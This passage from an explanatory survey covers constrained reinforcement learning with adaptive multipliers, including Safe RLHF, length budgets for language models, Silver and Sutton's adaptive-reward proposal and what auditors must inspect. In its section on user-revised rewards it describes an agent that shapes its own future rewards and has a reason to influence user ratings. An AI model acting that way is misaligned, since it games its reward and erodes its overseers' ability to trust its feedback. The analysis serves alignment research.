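Calvo-Fullana and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the usual method in 2021. Their guarantee covers the sequence of actions an agent takes while the multipliers keep changing. They stress that stopping the updates at some round does not guarantee that the current policy is close to optimal.

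Later results show that Szepesvári's claim is true of the plain method but too strong in general. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) gives two algorithms that update the policy and the multiplier at the same speed and whose policies themselves converge. One adds an entropy bonus for the policy and a quadratic penalty on the multiplier. The other uses optimistic gradients, which update the policy and the multiplier using predictions of each other's next values, extrapolated from the latest ones.

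Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, keep the order that Szepesvári rejected. Their outer loop adjusts the multiplier, and for each multiplier the agent maximizes the combined reward plus an entropy bonus. The bonus leaves exactly one best policy for each multiplier, so a small change in the multiplier causes a small change in the policy. The last column of the table shows this with a bonus weight of 0.1 and the same starting multiplier and step size as the first column. In their test on a constrained problem with two actions, a standard method kept oscillating, while their method approached the best policy within the limit.

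Solving an entropy-regularized problem in every round takes a lot of computation, so Lu and colleagues also analyze agents that make only a few policy updates per round. With K updates per round and a good starting policy, getting within ε of the optimum takes about 1/ε^(2 + 3/2^K) updates in total. For K = 1 the exponent is 3.5, so reducing the error tenfold takes about 3,200 times as many updates. As K grows, the exponent approaches 2, and the same reduction takes closer to 100 times as many.

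If a team can't get the last policy to converge, it can deploy a mixture by drawing one of the saved policies at random. Lu and colleagues object that this requires storing every policy from training, and that the limit holds only on average over the draw. In the case shown in the table's first column, a team that drew once and deployed the result would have an even chance of getting an agent that ignores the limit.

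Their algorithm finally discards the intermediate policies and trains once more on the final multiplier, so the last reward, with the bonus added, is worth keeping. But that multiplier fits only one environment, which weakens the case that the reward states the task. In the L and R environment, the agent should stay in L just often enough to meet its limit. With a bonus weight of 0.1, the final multiplier is about 1.11 if the agent starts in L with probability 0.8, but should be about 0.93 if that probability is 0.6. In the second case, an agent trained on the saved 1.11 would stay 75% of the time, when it should stay a third of the time. The limit, a return of at least zero under r₁, is the same in both cases.

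### Constrained training of language models

Adaptive multipliers are now a common way to train language models under limits. The usual method for making a model helpful is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of responses and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The reward model then supplies the reward. In 2023 Dai and colleagues introduced Safe RLHF, which adds a cost model that learns from similar comparisons how harmful a response is. Safe RLHF trains the language model on the reward minus λ times the cost and adjusts the multiplier λ during training.

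Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, explain that the cost of every possible response would ideally stay at or below zero, but that this problem is hard to solve with neural networks. Researchers therefore limit the average cost instead. A model that gives nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of +9 has an average cost of zero, so it meets the limit. "Constrained to be safe" therefore describes the model's expected cost and doesn't guarantee that each response is safe.

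Response length is simpler to limit. Long reasoning makes models slow and expensive to run, so developers limit how many tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, they can use. *LACONIC* (2026) maximizes the task reward while keeping the average response length at or below a budget of B tokens. The model's reward is the task reward minus λ(L − B)/B, where L is the length of the response. With a budget of 2,000 tokens and λ = 0.4, a response of 3,000 tokens loses 0.2 and one of 1,000 gains 0.2. Because the limit applies to the average, the model can use more tokens on an olympiad problem than on simple arithmetic.

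*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) adjusts a separate multiplier for each of several limits, so training puts more weight on whichever limits the model is currently violating.

Oscillation is also a concern in language model training. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) applies optimistic updates to both the model and the multipliers to damp the oscillation of simple methods like Safe RLHF. It also criticizes earlier work for assuming that training can find the exact best distribution over responses, which a large neural network may be unable to represent. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates the multiplier in an inner loop while the language model stays fixed, then updates the model, the order Szepesvári recommended.

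### Adaptive multipliers against fixed weights

Du and colleagues tested both approaches in one study. They started from a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 that had already learned to follow instructions, and trained it on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of human comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness. They used the helpfulness comparisons first, then the harmlessness comparisons. The second stage reused the first-stage model as its source of information about helpfulness, so they didn't need to train a separate reward model.

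The second stage used a fixed λ of 1, 2, 3 or 4. An adaptive version trained the finished λ = 2 model further, for less than an hour on four GPUs. In this version, a publicly available cost model estimated the current model's average cost, and the training procedure then adjusted λ. Other networks scored the responses on two test sets for helpfulness and harmlessness.

Both versions beat all the earlier methods in the comparison on questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. On the PKU-SafeRLHF test set, the fixed weights of 2, 3 and 4 beat almost all the earlier methods, and the adaptive version did significantly better than its λ = 2 starting point. Beaver-v3, a model trained with Safe RLHF, beat both versions on that test set, but it required training three models rather than two.

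The gain from adapting is weak evidence that changing the multiplier helped, since the adaptive version also had extra training and an extra cost model. A fair test would give a fixed-weight run the same additional hour. The fixed weights also did well without any of the machinery that the convergence theorem requires. The theorem's guarantee applies to a model drawn at random from all K rounds, not to the model from the last round.

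Fixed weights can do this well partly because Du and colleagues' objective, like most language-model training, penalizes moving away from the original model. This penalty, like the entropy bonus, leaves exactly one best policy for each λ. If β is the weight of the penalty, that policy gives each response a probability proportional to its original probability times exp((r − λc)/β), where r is the reward and c the cost. The correct value of λ therefore determines the right model, and adjusting λ during training is a way of searching for that value.

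In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) do that search separately. They keep the language model frozen and change only how it picks its output. They find λ on a small calibration set and then keep it fixed. A small set is enough because the penalty reduces the problem to minimizing a convex function of one number. When the system generates several complete responses and keeps the one with the highest combined score, the calibrated λ corresponds to the solution of the constrained problem. When the score guides each token instead, they claim only that the method is a principled heuristic.

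Adaptive multipliers are useful in practice because they let designers state a limit in units they understand. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained RL*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues say that adding another weighted term to the reward for each new requirement scales poorly as tasks become more complex. They instead give each requirement a cost of 1 when a certain condition holds and 0 otherwise, so the average cost is the share of time that condition holds. A designer can then write "off the road at most 2% of the time" without guessing what weight would produce it. They scale the multipliers so that many requirements can coexist, and when the agent is breaking its limits, they give the main reward an adaptive weight tied to how often the agent completes the task.

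*Leash* (2025) reports that an adaptive length penalty cut reasoning models' token use by about 60% on average while accuracy held steady or improved. Training converged faster than with a constant penalty on the two small models tested. This supports adaptive multipliers as a training technique. It isn't evidence about whether the penalty specifies the task, because the developers had already specified it by choosing a token budget.

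### Rewards that users revise

Silver co-wrote *Reward is Enough*, and Sutton's reward hypothesis started the debate. The two have since proposed a changing reward themselves. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) predict that agents will soon learn mostly from long streams of their own interaction with the world. They want these agents to have grounded rewards, which measure what an action led to, such as exam results or a resting heart rate. If an expert instead judges each action before its consequences are known, the agent is limited to ideas that the expert already appreciates.

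They concede that pursuing a single signal of this kind doesn't seem to suit a general assistant, which must do whatever its users want. They sketch one possible solution, a reward function that adapts. A neural network could take in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and output a scalar reward. For a user who wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. Over time, the network would learn from the user's feedback, such as how satisfied they are, to choose and combine the signals better.

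Silver and Sutton describe this as two-level optimization, with user feedback as the top-level goal and the grounded signals below it. They add in a footnote that one can view the feedback as a single reward that forms the agent's overall objective. The adapted reward is then an intrinsic reward that the agent constructs to maximize that objective.

By their own account, the feedback defines the goal and the adapted reward is a means of reaching it. This combines the tool reading of the changing reward with a defense of the reward hypothesis at the level of the feedback. The position is coherent, and it has an advantage over the game for convex goals because users only have to react to what they get, while the game requires someone to write down f before training starts.

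But the feedback then has to reflect everything the goal requires. Users remember, so their ratings can depend on the past. Someone who wants to do strength training on 70% of days can rate each month by how close it came to 70%, which covers the realized criterion. Individual ratings can't cover goals about how behavior is spread across many people. For example, an agent that advises a whole city may need to spread gym visits evenly over the day, and no single user sees enough to rate that.

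Satisfaction may also differ from fitness, and an agent that plans ahead has a reason to influence the ratings themselves. In the 70/30 example, an agent that understood how its rewards changed kept the share of first actions low so that it could collect higher rewards later. Silver and Sutton want agents that pursue goals over months or years, so they can't assume that the agent treats each version of the reward as given. They compare their arrangement to how people set goals for each other and revise them when someone games the system, and they accept that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a reply that quotes their proposal at length, argues that the proposal leaves the central problem open.

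Silver and Sutton hope that a little human data will support a lot of autonomous learning. The agent would then learn a great deal between corrections, so its policy would change quickly while its reward changed slowly. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of steps and sleep. An agent that optimizes it fully may have the user walking late into the night, and after enough complaints it may keep them in bed all day. A reward network could avoid this by scoring each day as a whole, for example by giving almost no reward for any day with less than seven hours of sleep. The reward itself would then balance steps against sleep, leaving less for feedback to correct.

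### What an auditor has to inspect

If a system's reward is fixed, its current reward shows what the system is training toward, apart from any bonus or penalty added to it. If the reward changes, the current reward can be badly misleading. Two examples are the token budget and the length penalty in *Thinking Fast and Right* (2025), both used to shorten a model's answers. The length penalty rises while the model's accuracy stays high compared with a reference value and eases when accuracy drops.

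Suppose two developers use these two rules, and today both reward correct answers minus the same penalty for length. The first wants the most accurate answers that fit a budget of 2,500 tokens, and the second wants the shortest answers that keep accuracy at or above a reference of 85%. Both models currently answer 80% of questions correctly and use 3,000 tokens on average. The first model is over budget, so its length penalty goes up. The second is less accurate than the reference, so its length penalty goes down. You couldn't tell the developers' goals apart from today's reward alone.

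The auditor therefore needs the goal function. For a limit, the auditor needs to know the threshold, what measures the limited quantity, and whether the limit applies to the average or to every response. For instance, a threshold of zero can't be interpreted without the cost model whose scale it uses.

The update rule needs inspection too, because a correct goal function doesn't ensure that the reward will enforce it. *When Rewards Disagree* (2026) gives all the constants of one such rule, which it uses as a baseline. The weight on the length reward starts at 1 and can't go above 5. After each training step, it changes by 0.01 times the fraction by which the average length exceeds a target of 2,500 tokens. If answers stay at twice the target, the weight rises by 0.01 per step and takes 400 steps to reach its maximum. A run that stopped after 100 steps would end with a weight of 2 and answers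 still twice the target length.

That rule also uses information that the agent's reward leaves out. The length reward is the same for every response below the target, so it can't show how far below the target the model is. The developers therefore base the update on the measured length, and an auditor couldn't reconstruct the update from a log of rewards alone.

Setting a maximum on the multiplier can prevent it from enforcing the limit at all. If the multiplier in Szepesvári's example could not rise above 0.9, it would climb to 0.9 and stay there, and the agent would never take the first action, even though the goal function requires it half the time. Du and colleagues keep λ below a maximum that they tune by experiment, and *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* also sets one. Developers can check for this problem directly by measuring the trained policy's behavior against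 the goal function, over enough runs to estimate an average if the limit is on the average.

The auditor also has to know whether the update is still running. An agent like the one Calvo-Fullana and colleagues describe meets its limits only while its multipliers keep changing, so switching off the update to save computation would change what the agent does. The single policy that Lu and colleagues produce is fixed after training. If conditions in use differ from those in training, somebody has to notice and retrain it using the original limit.
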